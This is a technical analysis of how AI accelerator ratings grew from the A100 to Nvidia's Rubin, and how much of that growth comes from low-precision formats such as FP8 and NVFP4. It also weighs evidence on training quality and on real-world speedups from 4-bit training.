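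Rubin recovered much of the FP64 speed, but its rating of 33 teraFLOP/s per GPU is half the H100's. According to HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet*, software can reach 200 teraFLOP/s by emulating FP64 on the matrix units, but this doesn't fully replace FP64 hardware. In November 2026 Nvidia revealed a separate chip for scientific simulation, Rubin HPC. The ordinary Rubin has 28,672 general-purpose cores, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reveals Rubin HPC, a GPU with 50,000+ CUDA cores* (2026).

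Ratings per transistor show the same shift. BF16 speed has grown roughly in proportion to transistor count since 2022, and FP8 speed did too until Rubin. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, the GB200's GPU 208 billion and Rubin 336 billion. All three chips are rated at about 12 teraFLOP/s per billion transistors in BF16. In FP8, the figure is 25 for the H100, 24 for the GB200 and 52 for Rubin.

### Separating the sources of past growth

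Short formats were raising chip ratings years before Nvidia introduced NVFP4. In *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), Epoch AI studied 47 AI chips and found that ratings in FP32, once the usual format for training, doubled every 2.3 years. Compared with FP32 on the same chip, the average rating was about 5 times higher in TF32 (a 19-bit Nvidia format), 8 times higher in 16-bit formats and 13 times higher in 8-bit integers. Epoch AI equated such gains with three to nine years of ordinary progress.

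In a later analysis with more chips, Epoch AI credits short number formats with about half of the total improvement since they appeared. That is consistent with FP32 ratings doubling every 2.3 years. At that rate, they would grow about 15-fold over nine years, and moving from FP32 to 8-bit integers would multiply the rating by another 13, so each accounts for about half of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

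Much of the gain that Epoch AI assigns to formats, though, came from moving work out of general-purpose circuits and into matrix units, not from using fewer bits. A chip maker can make that move only once. In the later analysis, TF32 is 6 times as fast as FP32, mostly because of the move to matrix units. Going from TF32 to 8-bit integers adds only about another factor of two on average.

The analysis also shows how easily sparse ratings can end up in growth estimates. It describes the H100 as 59 times faster in 8-bit integers than in FP32, but the ratings in its table, 2 petaFLOP/s and 67 teraFLOP/s, give a ratio of 30. Using the H100's sparse 8-bit rating instead gives 59.

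The growth over the six years from Nvidia's A100 to Rubin can be broken down the same way. The A100 does 312 teraFLOP/s in dense BF16, and Rubin's headline rating is 50 petaFLOP/s in sparse NVFP4, 160 times as much. The factors in the table multiply to 160.

| Source of growth, A100 to Rubin | Factor |
|---|---|
| Two dies per package instead of one | 2.0 |
| More transistors per die | 3.1 |
| More BF16 speed per transistor (design and clock) | 2.1 |
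| Moving from 16 bits to 4, at the old rate of two per halving | 4.0 |
| Extra width for short formats | 2.2 |
| Sparsity | 1.4 |
| Total | 160 |

The first three factors multiply to give the 12.8-fold growth in BF16 ratings. Most of the second factor comes from better manufacturing, as Nvidia moved from a 7-nanometre process to a 3-nanometre one. Almost none of it comes from larger dies. The A100's die measured 826 square millimetres and the H100's 814, and Rubin's dies are also as large as chip-making machines can print in one piece, so Nvidia can add silicon only by adding dies. All of the third factor came from the step between the A100 and the H100.

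Changing the format multiplied the rating by 8.75, the product of the 4.0 and 2.2 factors. On a log scale, that is 43% of the headline growth, close to Epoch AI's figure of half. The total can be split in other ways. Starting from FP8, for example, would give a larger design factor and a smaller format factor.

Some of the increases in compute that Nvidia claims are far larger than the growth in its chips' ratings. Jon Peddie Research (2026) reported that Huang described the Vera Rubin platform as a 40-million-fold increase in compute over ten years. The P100, Nvidia's leading data-centre chip of 2016, was rated at about 11 teraFLOP/s in FP32. Even Rubin's sparse rating is only about 4,500 times that, so the remaining factor of almost 9,000 presumably comes from comparing systems with very different numbers of chips.

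### How many halvings remain

The fastest dense rating on Nvidia's chips rose from 1.98 petaFLOP/s on the H100 in 2022 to 35 on Rubin in 2026, a 17.7-fold increase, or a doubling about every year. The BF16 rating quadrupled over the same period, doubling every two years, which is close to the old FP32 trend. The extra growth in the fastest rating came from changes in number format, and there are good reasons to doubt that such gains can continue for long.

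Nvidia went from 16 bits to 4 in two halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. At the old rate of a doubling per halving, those two would raise ratings by a factor of four, less than half of what formats contributed between the A100 and Rubin. The real gain would probably be smaller. A 2-bit number has only four possible values, so it would rely even more on shared scaling factors, which also take up space. With NVFP4's block scales, 2-bit numbers would take 2.5 bits each, compared with 4.5 for 4-bit numbers, so halving the format would cut the data by a factor of 1.8.

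Nvidia could instead keep the 4-bit format and widen the units again. By the crude multiplier count above, it could double them once more before the 4-bit multipliers need as much area as the BF16 ones, so this option is limited too. Each doubling also requires the chip to deliver twice as much data to its matrix units in each cycle.

Shorter number formats raise a chip's peak FLOP/s only if the chip has hardware for them. Nvidia's data sheets give 6-bit and 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP6 and FP8) the same rating, so a developer who moves from FP8 to FP6 saves memory but gains no peak FLOP/s.

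One reply to this argument is that engineers already work below 4 bits. Rubin has a mode that stores each weight as a 3-bit index into a table of eight FP8 values. Each block of 512 weights shares one table, so a weight takes 3.125 bits, including its share of the table. Software can choose the eight values to suit the block, for instance by spacing them closely where most weights lie. Ibarra and colleagues calculate that the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, take up about 1,094 gigabytes this way, compared with 1,488 in MXFP4.

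The mode is good evidence that 3-bit storage is practical, but it doesn't extend the trend in ratings, because the matrix unit looks up each weight and then multiplies in FP8, which on Rubin has half the peak rate of NVFP4. The mode helps by reducing the data read from memory, since those reads often limit how quickly a model generates output. It can't transpose the weight matrix, which the backward pass of training requires, so for now it looks like a tool for inference.

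A 2-bit format with its own matrix units would help justify extending the NVFP4 trend past Rubin. Unless Nvidia announces one, a forecaster who extends the trend is assuming a gain with no announced source.

### Rubin Ultra and Feynman

Nvidia's next two products give little help in choosing a trend. Rubin Ultra, planned for 2027, has one widely reported figure. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that each GPU has four compute dies and delivers 100 petaFLOP/s in FP4, but did not specify whether the figure is dense or sparse. It is probably sparse, because it is exactly twice Rubin's sparse rating of 50 petaFLOP/s and the package has twice as many dies. The dense NVFP4 rating would then be about 70 petaFLOP/s.

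An older set of figures also suggests that Rubin Ultra is no faster per die than Rubin in either format. A comparison of Nvidia systems by Andy Sun lists a 600-kilowatt rack, apparently the one planned for Rubin Ultra, at 15 exaFLOP/s in FP4 and 5 in FP8. Divided among 144 packages, these come to 104 and 35 petaFLOP/s, about twice Rubin's sparse NVFP4 and dense FP8 ratings, for a package with twice as many dies. Sun labels the FP4 row dense, but it also includes Rubin's 3.6 exaFLOP/s, which Nvidia marks as sparse.

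Even the figure of 100 may be out of date. On 30 June 2026, Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, relayed a report that Nvidia had dropped the four-die package over manufacturing concerns. A two-die Rubin Ultra would probably be rated near 50, like Rubin, unless Nvidia also raised the clock speed or changed the matrix units.

The rack may be late as well. A week later, James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, reported SemiAnalysis's account that circuit-board problems had held up the rack. Huang responded in mid-July by promising "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin, and the company said its roadmap was intact, but Huang did not address the reported delay (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). A late rack would change how many GPUs Nvidia can link together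 and when, but not the rating of each GPU.

Even less is known about Feynman, due in 2028. Nvidia has announced a system called the NVL1152, which links 1,152 GPUs across eight racks, but coverage of it from Nvidia's March 2026 conference gives no FLOP/s figure in any format, dense or sparse. Ibarra and colleagues describe Feynman as a completely new architecture that stacks chips vertically and has instructions for moving sparse data efficiently. Stacking would let Nvidia put more silicon in a package without printing larger dies, which could raise ratings in every format. The sparse instructions suggest that Feynman's headline figure may be sparse too.

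## Whether models can be trained in 8-bit and 4-bit formats

A forecaster can use Rubin's FP8 or NVFP4 rating for training only if a model trained in that format turns out about as good as one trained in BF16. To check, researchers train the same model on the same data in two formats and compare the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. They usually report a relative gap:

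loss gap = (loss in the shorter format − loss in the reference format) ÷ loss in the reference format

Loss falls very slowly as a training run gets longer, so making up even a 1% gap in loss can take a lot of compute. Researchers also compare benchmark scores, which are closer to what users care about but vary more from run to run.

### Where rounding does harm

Random rounding errors mostly cancel when a chip adds up thousands of products, but errors that consistently go in the same direction build up. Gradients, the error signals in the backward pass, are especially prone to such consistent errors. For example, if a gradient is 0.2 after scaling and the nearest 4-bit values are 0 and 0.5, ordinary rounding turns it into 0. If the gradient stays near 0.2, the chip loses that part of the signal at every step.

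Stochastic rounding fixes this by making the choice random. The chip rounds 0.2 up to 0.5 40% of the time and down to 0 the other 60%, so the average is still 0.2. According to *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter test model needed this to train properly. It helps only with gradients, though. When Nvidia's researchers used it on weights or activations in a smaller model, training diverged, meaning the loss shot up. They suspect this happened because random rounding makes larger individual errors than rounding to the nearest value.

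Giving each block of 16 values its own scale limits the damage from an outlier, but the other 15 values in the block still lose precision. Nvidia's recipe spreads each outlier out by multiplying the block by a Hadamard matrix, a grid of entries that are equal in size but differ in sign. A block with one 8 and fifteen zeros becomes sixteen values of size 2, which suit a shared scale much better. The software transforms both matrices before the chip multiplies them, and the two transforms cancel in the product. It also flips some signs at random, in case the outliers line up with the pattern of the grid.

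The backward pass transposes the weight matrix, so the blocks of 16 weights run along its columns instead of its rows, and the same weight can round to two different values. The backward pass then computes gradients for a slightly different model from the one used in the forward pass. Nvidia's recipe avoids this by giving each 16 by 16 tile of weights a single scale.

Softmax is sensitive for a different reason. Adding the same amount to every attention score in a row leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so the gradients of the scores in a row must sum to zero. If a row has two softmax weights, 0.7 and 0.3, with gradients 1 and −1, the backward pass computes the weighted average of these gradients, 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. It then subtracts 0.4 from each gradient and multiplies the results by the softmax weights, so the scores' gradients are 0.42 and −0.42.

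Common attention software calculates the 0.4 from the output it saved in the forward pass. If the forward and backward passes round differently, this calculation might return 0.35. The score gradients then become 0.455 and −0.405, which sum to 0.05 instead of zero. A positive sum pushes the highest score down the most, which flattens the model's attention a little, while a negative sum sharpens it.

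### What stays in higher precision

Because of these problems, a "4-bit" training run is really a mixture of formats. In Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter run, it looked like this:

| Part of the run | Format |
|---|---|
| Multiplications in 84% of the linear layers (layers that multiply by a weight matrix) | NVFP4 |
| Multiplications in the other 16%, at the start and end of the model | BF16 |
| Outputs of the 4-bit multiplications | BF16 or FP32 |
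| Attention's own multiplications, softmax, normalization, embeddings and output layer | BF16 or FP32 |
| Master copy of the weights, accumulated gradients and optimizer state | FP32 |

The 16% kept in BF16 is a safety margin. Training diverges if every linear layer uses 4 bits, because of the last few layers. Keeping only the model's final four blocks in BF16 also worked in a shorter test, so Nvidia could probably have moved more of the model to 4 bits.

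How much of the arithmetic this covers depends on the model. *HiFloat4 Format for Language Model Pre-training on Ascend NPUs* (Taghian, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei study, reports that linear layers other than the embedding and output layers account for 77% of compute in Llama3-8B and 96% in Qwen3-MoE-30B. The Qwen model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts, and nearly all of its compute is in them. If a developer trained Llama3-8B with 15% of its linear layers in BF16, only about 65% of the arithmetic would be in 4 bits.

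### Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter run

Nvidia trained the model twice on 10 trillion tokens, once in NVFP4 and once in FP8. The model replaces most attention layers with Mamba-2 layers, which carry information along a text with less computation. The gap in loss between the two runs stayed below 1% for the first 80% of training, then widened to slightly more than 1.5% as Nvidia lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update.

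The benchmark scores were close:

| Benchmarks | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 68.99 | 69.82 |
| Mathematics | 86.20 | 86.88 |
| Multilingual | 77.93 | 80.24 |
| Code | 59.52 | 56.67 |
| Common sense | 77.29 | 76.75 |

The abstract quotes the MMLU-Pro result, 62.58% against 62.62%, which is one of the smallest gaps. On other tests, the scores differ by around three points in either direction. NVFP4 was ahead by 3.2 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and behind by 3.2 on MBPP+, a coding test. Nvidia suspects the coding deficit is noise.

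Nvidia's coding deficit, which is 4.8% of the FP8 score, could be due to chance. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) reports training two other models three times each with an identical recipe. Average coding scores varied between repeats by 5.6% for one model and 6.8% for the other. The loss varied by less than 0.1% between repeats, so chance can't explain the loss gap.

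Nvidia also narrowed the gap by finishing the run in BF16. When it switched from NVFP4 to BF16 after 8.2 trillion tokens, shortly after the learning rate began to fall, the final loss matched the FP8 run's, with 18% of the training in BF16. Switching only the forward pass at the same point cut the gap from 1.5% to 0.5%, with about 6% of the computation in BF16. Switching only the backward pass didn't help. Switching for just the last 1% of the run brought the loss close to the FP8 run's but did not quite match it.

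The reference run used FP8, which itself tends to end up slightly behind BF16. Nvidia made a direct comparison with BF16 on a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens, and the gap was about 1.5%.

### Other tests of 4-bit training

Nvidia sells the chips, so a rival's results are useful. Taghian and colleagues compared NVFP4 and MXFP4 with HiFloat4, Huawei's own 4-bit format. In HiFloat4, 64 values share 32 bits of scaling information at three levels, down to groups of four values. It uses 4.5 bits per value, the same as NVFP4. They trained each model on 50 billion tokens, and the table shows the gap in final loss between each format, using its best recipe, and BF16.

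| Model | Parameters used per token | MXFP4 | NVFP4 | HiFloat4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPangu-1B | 1 billion | 1.75% | 1.26% | 1.25% |
| Qwen3-MoE-30B | 4.6 billion | 1.55% | 0.99% | 0.88% |
| Llama3-8B | 8 billion | 1.44% | 0.99% | 0.85% |

Huawei had an incentive to make NVFP4 look worse than HiFloat4, but NVFP4 still came within 1% of BF16 on the two larger models. The researchers concede that HiFloat4's lead over NVFP4 is too small to distinguish from run-to-run variation, and instead argue that HiFloat4 is simpler to use. On the 1-billion-parameter model, HiFloat4 reached a gap of 1.55% with no special techniques, while NVFP4 diverged unless the software also applied its FP32 scale to each whole matrix. No Ascend chip can do 4-bit multiplications of this kind yet, so the researchers simulated the rounding while doing the arithmetic in BF16, which is a fair test of accuracy but doesn't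 measure speed.

The Huawei runs were short, and the only linear layers they kept in BF16 were the embedding and output layers. In a longer run by Agrusa and colleagues, an 8-billion-parameter model with every layer in NVFP4 trained well for 300 billion tokens and then diverged.

Agrusa and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, tested which parts of the competing 4-bit recipes matter. They trained that model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts on up to 1 trillion tokens and compared the results with BF16. Their best recipe changes how the software picks scales and rounds gradients. One change lets the software map the largest value in each block to either 4 or 6, whichever gives the smaller error, because the 4-bit format has no value in between.

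With the last 15% of the layers in BF16, the final gap was just under 1.2% for the smaller model and 0.81% for the larger one. Nvidia's 2025 recipe did worse by 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points, respectively. Nearly all the benchmark differences between the two recipes were within the noise.

In the study, the ranking of the recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better early on. A short test can therefore show that a recipe is unstable, but not that it will match BF16 over trillions of tokens.

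### Runs with hundreds of billions of parameters

*Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, March 2026) reports 4-bit training of a 671-billion-parameter model on 256 Hopper GPUs, but every matrix multiplication ran in FP8 because Hopper has no 4-bit matrix units. The run used FP4 only to store activations and to send them between GPUs in the forward pass. It tested speed and memory, not accuracy. The accuracy test used a 16-billion-parameter model trained on 160 billion tokens. Its final loss was 0.61% above BF16, compared with 0.29% for ordinary FP8. A forecaster should count a run like this at the FP8 rating.

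Better evidence comes from *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia's report on a mixture-of-experts model that uses 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters for each token. Nvidia pretrained it on 20 trillion tokens with real NVFP4 multiplications, and called it the largest demonstration of stable and accurate NVFP4 training that it knew of. The last 15% of the layers, the attention projections and a few other parts stayed in higher precision.

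Training the whole model again in BF16 would have been very expensive, so Nvidia took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each one in BF16 for another 74 billion tokens. The NVFP4 run's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than that of the BF16 copies, a smaller gap than in any of the full comparisons above.

That figure is probably too favourable, since the BF16 copies started from weights that had been trained in 4 bits. In the copies from 5 and 10 trillion tokens, the gap was also still growing when the test ended, from about 0.27% to about 0.33%. In the copy from 16 trillion tokens it shrank to 0.03%, but both versions were diverging by then, so that result is weak evidence.

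The run diverged twice. The first time, after about 8 trillion tokens, Nvidia traced the problem to a shortcut, summing the output layer's gradients in BF16 instead of FP32. Two auxiliary parts of the model contributed only small amounts to those sums, and these were lost to rounding. BF16 has steps of 0.0078 just above 1, so adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1. Going back to FP32 for the sums fixed the problem.

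Nvidia never found the cause of the second divergence, at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to BF16 didn't help, which suggests that 4-bit arithmetic was not the immediate cause, although it may have done damage earlier in the run. Nvidia got past the problem by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate sooner, and it ended the run at 20 trillion tokens.

The run took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the usual rule, with 55 billion parameters per token, or about nine times as much as the 12-billion-parameter run. Nvidia's NVFP4 paper estimated that a frontier model in 2025 took tens to hundreds of yottaFLOP to train, or at least 10²⁵ FLOP, so even this run was smaller than the ones that matter most to a compute forecast.

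### The remaining gap in 8-bit training

FP8 training is better established, but developers have generally used FP8 for linear layers and kept attention's own multiplications in higher precision. Tang and colleagues studied what goes wrong when those multiplications also use FP8.

Their main model had 1.67 billion parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens. Its loss on held-out text was 1.418 with attention in BF16 and FP32, 1.897 with a simple FP8 version of attention that used the saved-output shortcut, and 1.611 with Nvidia's FP8 attention software. The two FP8 losses were 34% and 14% higher than the first loss, and these gaps are far larger than any of the 4-bit gaps above.

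The damage depended on scale. In a model with 569 million parameters, the simple FP8 version ended only 1.1% behind, and its benchmark scores hardly changed. At 5.29 billion parameters, it ended 45% behind. When a finished model was trained further on longer texts, a visible gap opened after about 20 billion tokens. One design that mixed attention with Mamba-2 layers showed almost no gap, although the inner workings of its attention layers were badly distorted.

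Their fix, Delta-Matching, drops the shortcut. It recomputes the weighted average from the unrounded softmax weights and the same rounded numbers that the rest of the backward pass uses, so the score gradients sum to zero again. With it, the loss was within 0.003 of the reference at all three sizes. If the method holds up in larger models, developers could run nearly all of their matrix multiplications in FP8. They tested it only up to 5.29 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens, and their results show why that is too small to settle whether it will.

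### What developers have disclosed

The best-known early example of FP8 training at scale is DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek ran the multiplications for most linear layers in FP8, in both the forward and backward passes, and left attention, normalization, the embeddings and the output layer in higher precision. The developers of Ling-1T, a trillion-parameter model from 2025, took a similar approach and reported a loss within 0.25% of that of BF16 training after 900 billion tokens.

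Nvidia has disclosed the most about 4-bit pretraining. Tang and colleagues list the Nemotron 3 family as pretrained in NVFP4 on up to 25 trillion tokens. Nemotron 3 Ultra used the same recipe as the smaller Nemotron 3 Super. Moonshot made more limited use of a 4-bit format for Kimi K3, applying MXFP4 to the expert weights during post-training, the shorter phase that turns a pretrained model into a useful assistant. Neither the format nor its use in that phase justifies counting Kimi K3's pretraining at a chip's 4-bit rating.

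A model's release format doesn't reliably indicate its training format. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) compares BF16, FP8 and NVFP4 versions of the finished model, which score 83.73, 83.63 and 83.33 on MMLU-Pro. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) has a similar table, in which the BF16 and NVFP4 versions both score 52.20 on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Verified. These tables show that rounding a finished model barely lowers its benchmark scores, which is useful for inference. But a developer can round a model this way even if it was trained entirely in BF16.

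The leading closed labs mostly don't disclose which formats they train in. Zhang and colleagues mention a rumour that OpenAI trained its open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B in a 4-bit format, but add that no public document describes how it was trained. Forecasters therefore have to guess the format of the largest runs from the hardware and from what more open developers do.

### Epoch AI's adoption forecast

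Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) provides a base rate for that guess. Epoch AI used a language model to search the technical reports and code of 837 notable models released between 2008 and 2025 for the training format, and could identify it for 272. In a manual check of 194 cases, 8 of the automated labels were wrong.

FP16 and BF16 were each adopted by some developers in their first two years, used in half of new models by about the third, and the default within five. In May 2025, Epoch AI judged that FP8 was just emerging and could become the standard by around 2028, and that 4-bit training might follow later.

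Disclosures since then suggest that developers of large language models are adopting FP8 ahead of that schedule. Nvidia's 2025 paper on NVFP4 described FP8 training as widely adopted. In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues called low-precision training a standard technique for large language models. Agrusa and colleagues (2026) treat FP8 as a stage the field has already reached on its way to 4 bits.

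This doesn't refute the forecast. The examples come mostly from people who work on low-precision training, and a developer who still uses BF16 has little reason to write a paper about it. Epoch AI's survey also gives small academic models the same weight as frontier models.

Weighting models equally is the bigger problem for compute forecasts. Epoch AI found that models that adopt a new format early tend to be near the frontier, often around or above the 90th percentile of training compute for their year. If so, most of the world's training FLOP can move to a format well before most models do, and a forecaster who waits until 2028 to switch to the FP8 rating is probably too late.

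The same pattern suggests rough dates for 4-bit training. If the cycle started in 2025, when Blackwell was shipping in large numbers and Nvidia published its recipe, half of new models would train in 4 bits by about 2028, and 4 bits would be the default by about 2030. The estimate rests on only two past cycles, though, and neither earlier format needed as many special techniques as NVFP4 does. Still, Nemotron 3 shows that one large developer was willing to train a flagship model in NVFP4 within about a year.

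### Whether a 4-bit operation is worth a 16-bit one

Suppose two developers train the same model on the same tokens, one in BF16 and the other in NVFP4, and both reach the same loss. The rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives both runs the same compute, which seems right because the results are equally good. Both runs needed the same number of operations, though each 4-bit operation took fewer hardware resources. Counting a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one would wrongly imply that the second developer needed only a quarter of the compute.

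The objection is that the losses don't quite match. Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and its training data, and researchers have extended them to cover precision. A simple version is:

loss ≈ A ÷ (e_N × N)^α + B ÷ (e_D × D)^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. The terms e_N and e_D are efficiencies, equal to 1 at full precision and lower in shorter formats. An e_N of 0.9 means the model performs like one with 10% fewer parameters. Agrusa and colleagues credit this approach to an earlier method called Quartet, which links rounding errors in the forward pass to lost parameters and biased gradients in the backward pass to wasted data.

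Training compute is proportional to N × D, so its useful share is roughly e_N × e_D. If e_N and e_D are both 0.95, a 4-bit operation is worth about 90% of a 16-bit one.

In Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter run, most of the loss gap came from the forward pass, which in these terms means lost parameters. But Agrusa and colleagues got their largest single improvement from changing the backward pass, so it isn't settled which of the two efficiencies matters more.

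There are no published efficiencies for the large 4-bit runs, but one of Nvidia's experiments allows a rough estimate of how many extra tokens it takes to close a loss gap. On the 8-billion-parameter model, final loss was about 2.5% higher with MXFP4 than with BF16, and about 1.5% higher with NVFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4. If loss falls as a power of the number of tokens, the exponent is ln(1.025 ÷ 1.015) ÷ ln(1.36), or about 0.032. Closing a loss gap of g then takes (1 + g)^(1/0.032) times as many tokens.

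| Loss gap | Example | Extra tokens needed | Worth of a 4-bit operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter run, 4-bit to the end | 60% | 0.63 |
| 0.8% | Agrusa and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter model | 28% | 0.78 |
| 0.3% | *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, against its BF16 copies | 10% | 0.91 |

These numbers are only indicative because they come from one experiment with one small model, and they probably make 4-bit training look worse than it is. The model had already trained on 125 tokens per parameter, so more data did little for it. A developer who could also enlarge the model would close the same gap with less extra compute. Switching to BF16 near the end of the run would also shrink the gap itself.

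Even in the worst row, an operation loses less than 40% of its value, while using Rubin's NVFP4 rating instead of its BF16 rating multiplies the estimate by 8.75. Counting 4-bit and 16-bit operations equally is therefore a reasonable first approximation for the parts of a run that use 4 bits. The approximation is less safe for runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, because no developer in these studies has published a comparison at that scale.

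## How much faster low-precision chips train in practice

Even if a 4-bit operation is worth about as much as a 16-bit one, a forecaster still needs to know how many 4-bit operations a chip completes in a real run. The GB200's dense NVFP4 rating is four times its BF16 rating, but in published tests on Blackwell chips, moving work to 4 bits sped up training by a factor of only 1.1 to 2.

### The partial-speedup formula

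A shorter format speeds up only the multiplications that use it. The rest of the job takes as long as before. Suppose that a share f of the original running time goes to those multiplications and that they now run s times as fast. The whole job then speeds up by:

speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

Faster multiplications shorten only the part of a training job spent on multiplying, a limit known as Amdahl's law. If multiplications take half the time and become four times as fast, the job takes 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625 of its old time, a speedup of 1.6. Making the multiplications infinitely fast would only raise the speedup to 2.

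Developers rarely publish f, but the formula gives it if they publish the measured speedup S:

f = (1 − 1 ÷ S) ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ s)

Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, measured how fast GB200 GPUs train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3-style model. Each GPU processed 18,812 tokens per second in BF16 and 27,622 in NVFP4 with Transformer Engine, Nvidia's library for low-precision training. The speedup S is therefore 1.47, and the ratio of ratings s is 10 ÷ 2.5 = 4, so f is (1 − 1/1.47) ÷ (1 − 1/4), or 0.43.

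The run therefore behaved as if 43% of its BF16 time had sped up by the full factor of four and the rest had not sped up. With f at 43%, no increase in the 4-bit rating could make this job more than about 1.7 times as fast as in BF16.

This f is an effective share, and the true share of time spent on multiplication is probably higher. Four-bit training adds work that BF16 training doesn't need, such as finding scales and rounding. The formula has no term for this work, which cancels some of the gain and makes f look smaller.

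Utilization gives a rough check. Hu's BF16 run did 1.09 petaFLOP/s of useful work, 44% of the GB200's BF16 rating, so multiplication would take 44% of the run time if it all ran at the rated speed. The close match is partly luck, since real multiplications run below the rated speed and about a fifth of the operations were in attention, which stayed in higher precision. Still, the check shows why a job with low BF16 utilization has little to gain from faster matrix units.

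### One chip in two formats

Training speedups already fell short of chip ratings at 8 bits. Hopper's FP8 rating is twice its BF16 rating, but Nvidia estimated that DeepSeek's FP8 recipe sped up training by only 38%. The recipe gives each small block of numbers its own scale. Hopper has no hardware for this, so software must apply the scales inside the multiplication loop. Recipes with one scale for a whole matrix ran faster on Hopper, but they don't handle matrices that mix very large and very small values as well.

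Blackwell applies block scales in hardware. In a talk at GTC 2025, Nvidia showed block-scaled FP8 training on Blackwell running 50–60% faster than BF16. The formula gives an effective f of 55% for DeepSeek's recipe on Hopper and 67–75% for the Blackwell result.

Hu's study is the most detailed comparison of 4-bit training. It covers Transformer Engine and custom code that combines rounding with the steps before and after it. Hu measured speeds in short tests on GB200 GPUs and trained a model with each recipe on 160 billion tokens to see how it affected the loss.

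| Recipe | Tokens per second per GPU | Speedup over BF16 | Final training loss against BF16 | Validation loss against BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,800 | 1.00 | – | – |
| Transformer Engine, NVFP4 in all 32 blocks | 27,600 | 1.47 | +1.3% | +0.4% |
| Transformer Engine, last 4 blocks in BF16 | 27,100 | 1.44 | +0.9% | +0.3% |
| Custom NVFP4 | 32,500 | 1.73 | +2.7% | +1.3% |
| Custom MXFP4 with Hadamard transform | 37,200 | 1.98 | +2.1% | −0.3% |
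| Custom MXFP4 without it | 37,900 | 2.01 | +6.5% | +6.7% |

By the rough conversion from loss to tokens in the previous section, the fastest recipe would need about seven times as many tokens to close its 6.5% gap in loss, far more than a doubling of speed could offset. Adding the Hadamard transform reduces the speed by less than 2% and removes most of the gap. That recipe even beat BF16 by 0.3% on validation text, though Hu ran each recipe only once, so the difference could be chance.

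The speedup of 2 also slightly overstates the format's benefit. The custom recipes processed four sequences at a time on each GPU, while the BF16 run processed two and recomputed more of its activations to save memory. BF16 might have benefited from some of the custom code's savings too. Transformer Engine's speedup of 1.47 is probably a better guide to what an ordinary developer would get from a GB200.

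The speedup was almost the same on AMD's chips. In *AdaHOP*, Kim, Khodamoradi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B in MXFP4 on AMD's MI350 series, using a method that finds the rows and columns with the largest outliers and multiplies only those in BF16. Throughput rose from 10,930 tokens per second in BF16 to 15,922, or 1.46 times as fast, and average benchmark scores stayed within 0.3 points of BF16. Plain MXFP4 was 1.61 times as fast as BF16, but the trained model's quality collapsed.

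Kim and colleagues also timed individual multiplications. One from the feed-forward layers took 4.76 ms in BF16. With AdaHOP, the multiplication itself took 1.65 ms, but rounding and the Hadamard transform added 0.45 ms and smaller steps added about 0.1 ms, so the whole operation was 2.13 times as fast as in BF16, rather than 2.9 times. A multiplication from the attention layers was only 1.26 times as fast. If every multiplication had sped up 2.13 times, the overall speedup of 1.46 times would imply an f of 59%. The attention multiplications sped up less, so the true f was higher.

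The smallest gain comes from *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (Hu, 2026), a second paper by the same author as the GB200 study. Hu trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 Blackwell GPUs with 4-bit arithmetic in attention's projections, the layers that produce the queries, keys and values and combine the output. Multiplying queries by keys also used 4 bits, while multiplying the result by the values used 8. Median throughput rose from 21,853 to 24,303 tokens per second per GPU, a speedup of 1.11. After 100 billion tokens, validation loss was 2.395, which is 3.9% higher than the 2.305 for BF16.

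This result says little about a run that uses 4 bits throughout. The paper's list of 4-bit parts covers attention only, so the feed-forward layers, which hold about four-fifths of the weights in each block of this model, presumably stayed in BF16. The result is more useful as a demonstration of how a gain shrinks between one operation and a whole run:

| What Hu timed on one GB200 | BF16 (ms) | Low precision (ms) | Speedup |
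|---|---|---|---|
| Core of attention's backward pass | 0.501 | 0.356 | 1.41 |
| The same, including preparation of the gradients | 0.501 | 0.508 | 0.99 |
| Whole attention layer, forward and backward | 2.656 | 2.133 | 1.25 |
| Whole training step, one sequence at a time | 260 | 240 | 1.08 |
| Whole training step, four sequences at a time | 855 | 752 | 1.14 |

Preparing the gradients in a suitable 8-bit format took up all the time saved by the faster backward pass. The layer was still faster overall because its forward pass and projections also sped up.

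We can also test the formula against these timings. The model's 32 attention layers take 32 × 2.656 = 85 milliseconds of the 260-millisecond step, so f is 33%. With s at 1.25, the formula predicts a speedup of 1.07, close to the measured 1.08.

### MLPerf Training across chip generations
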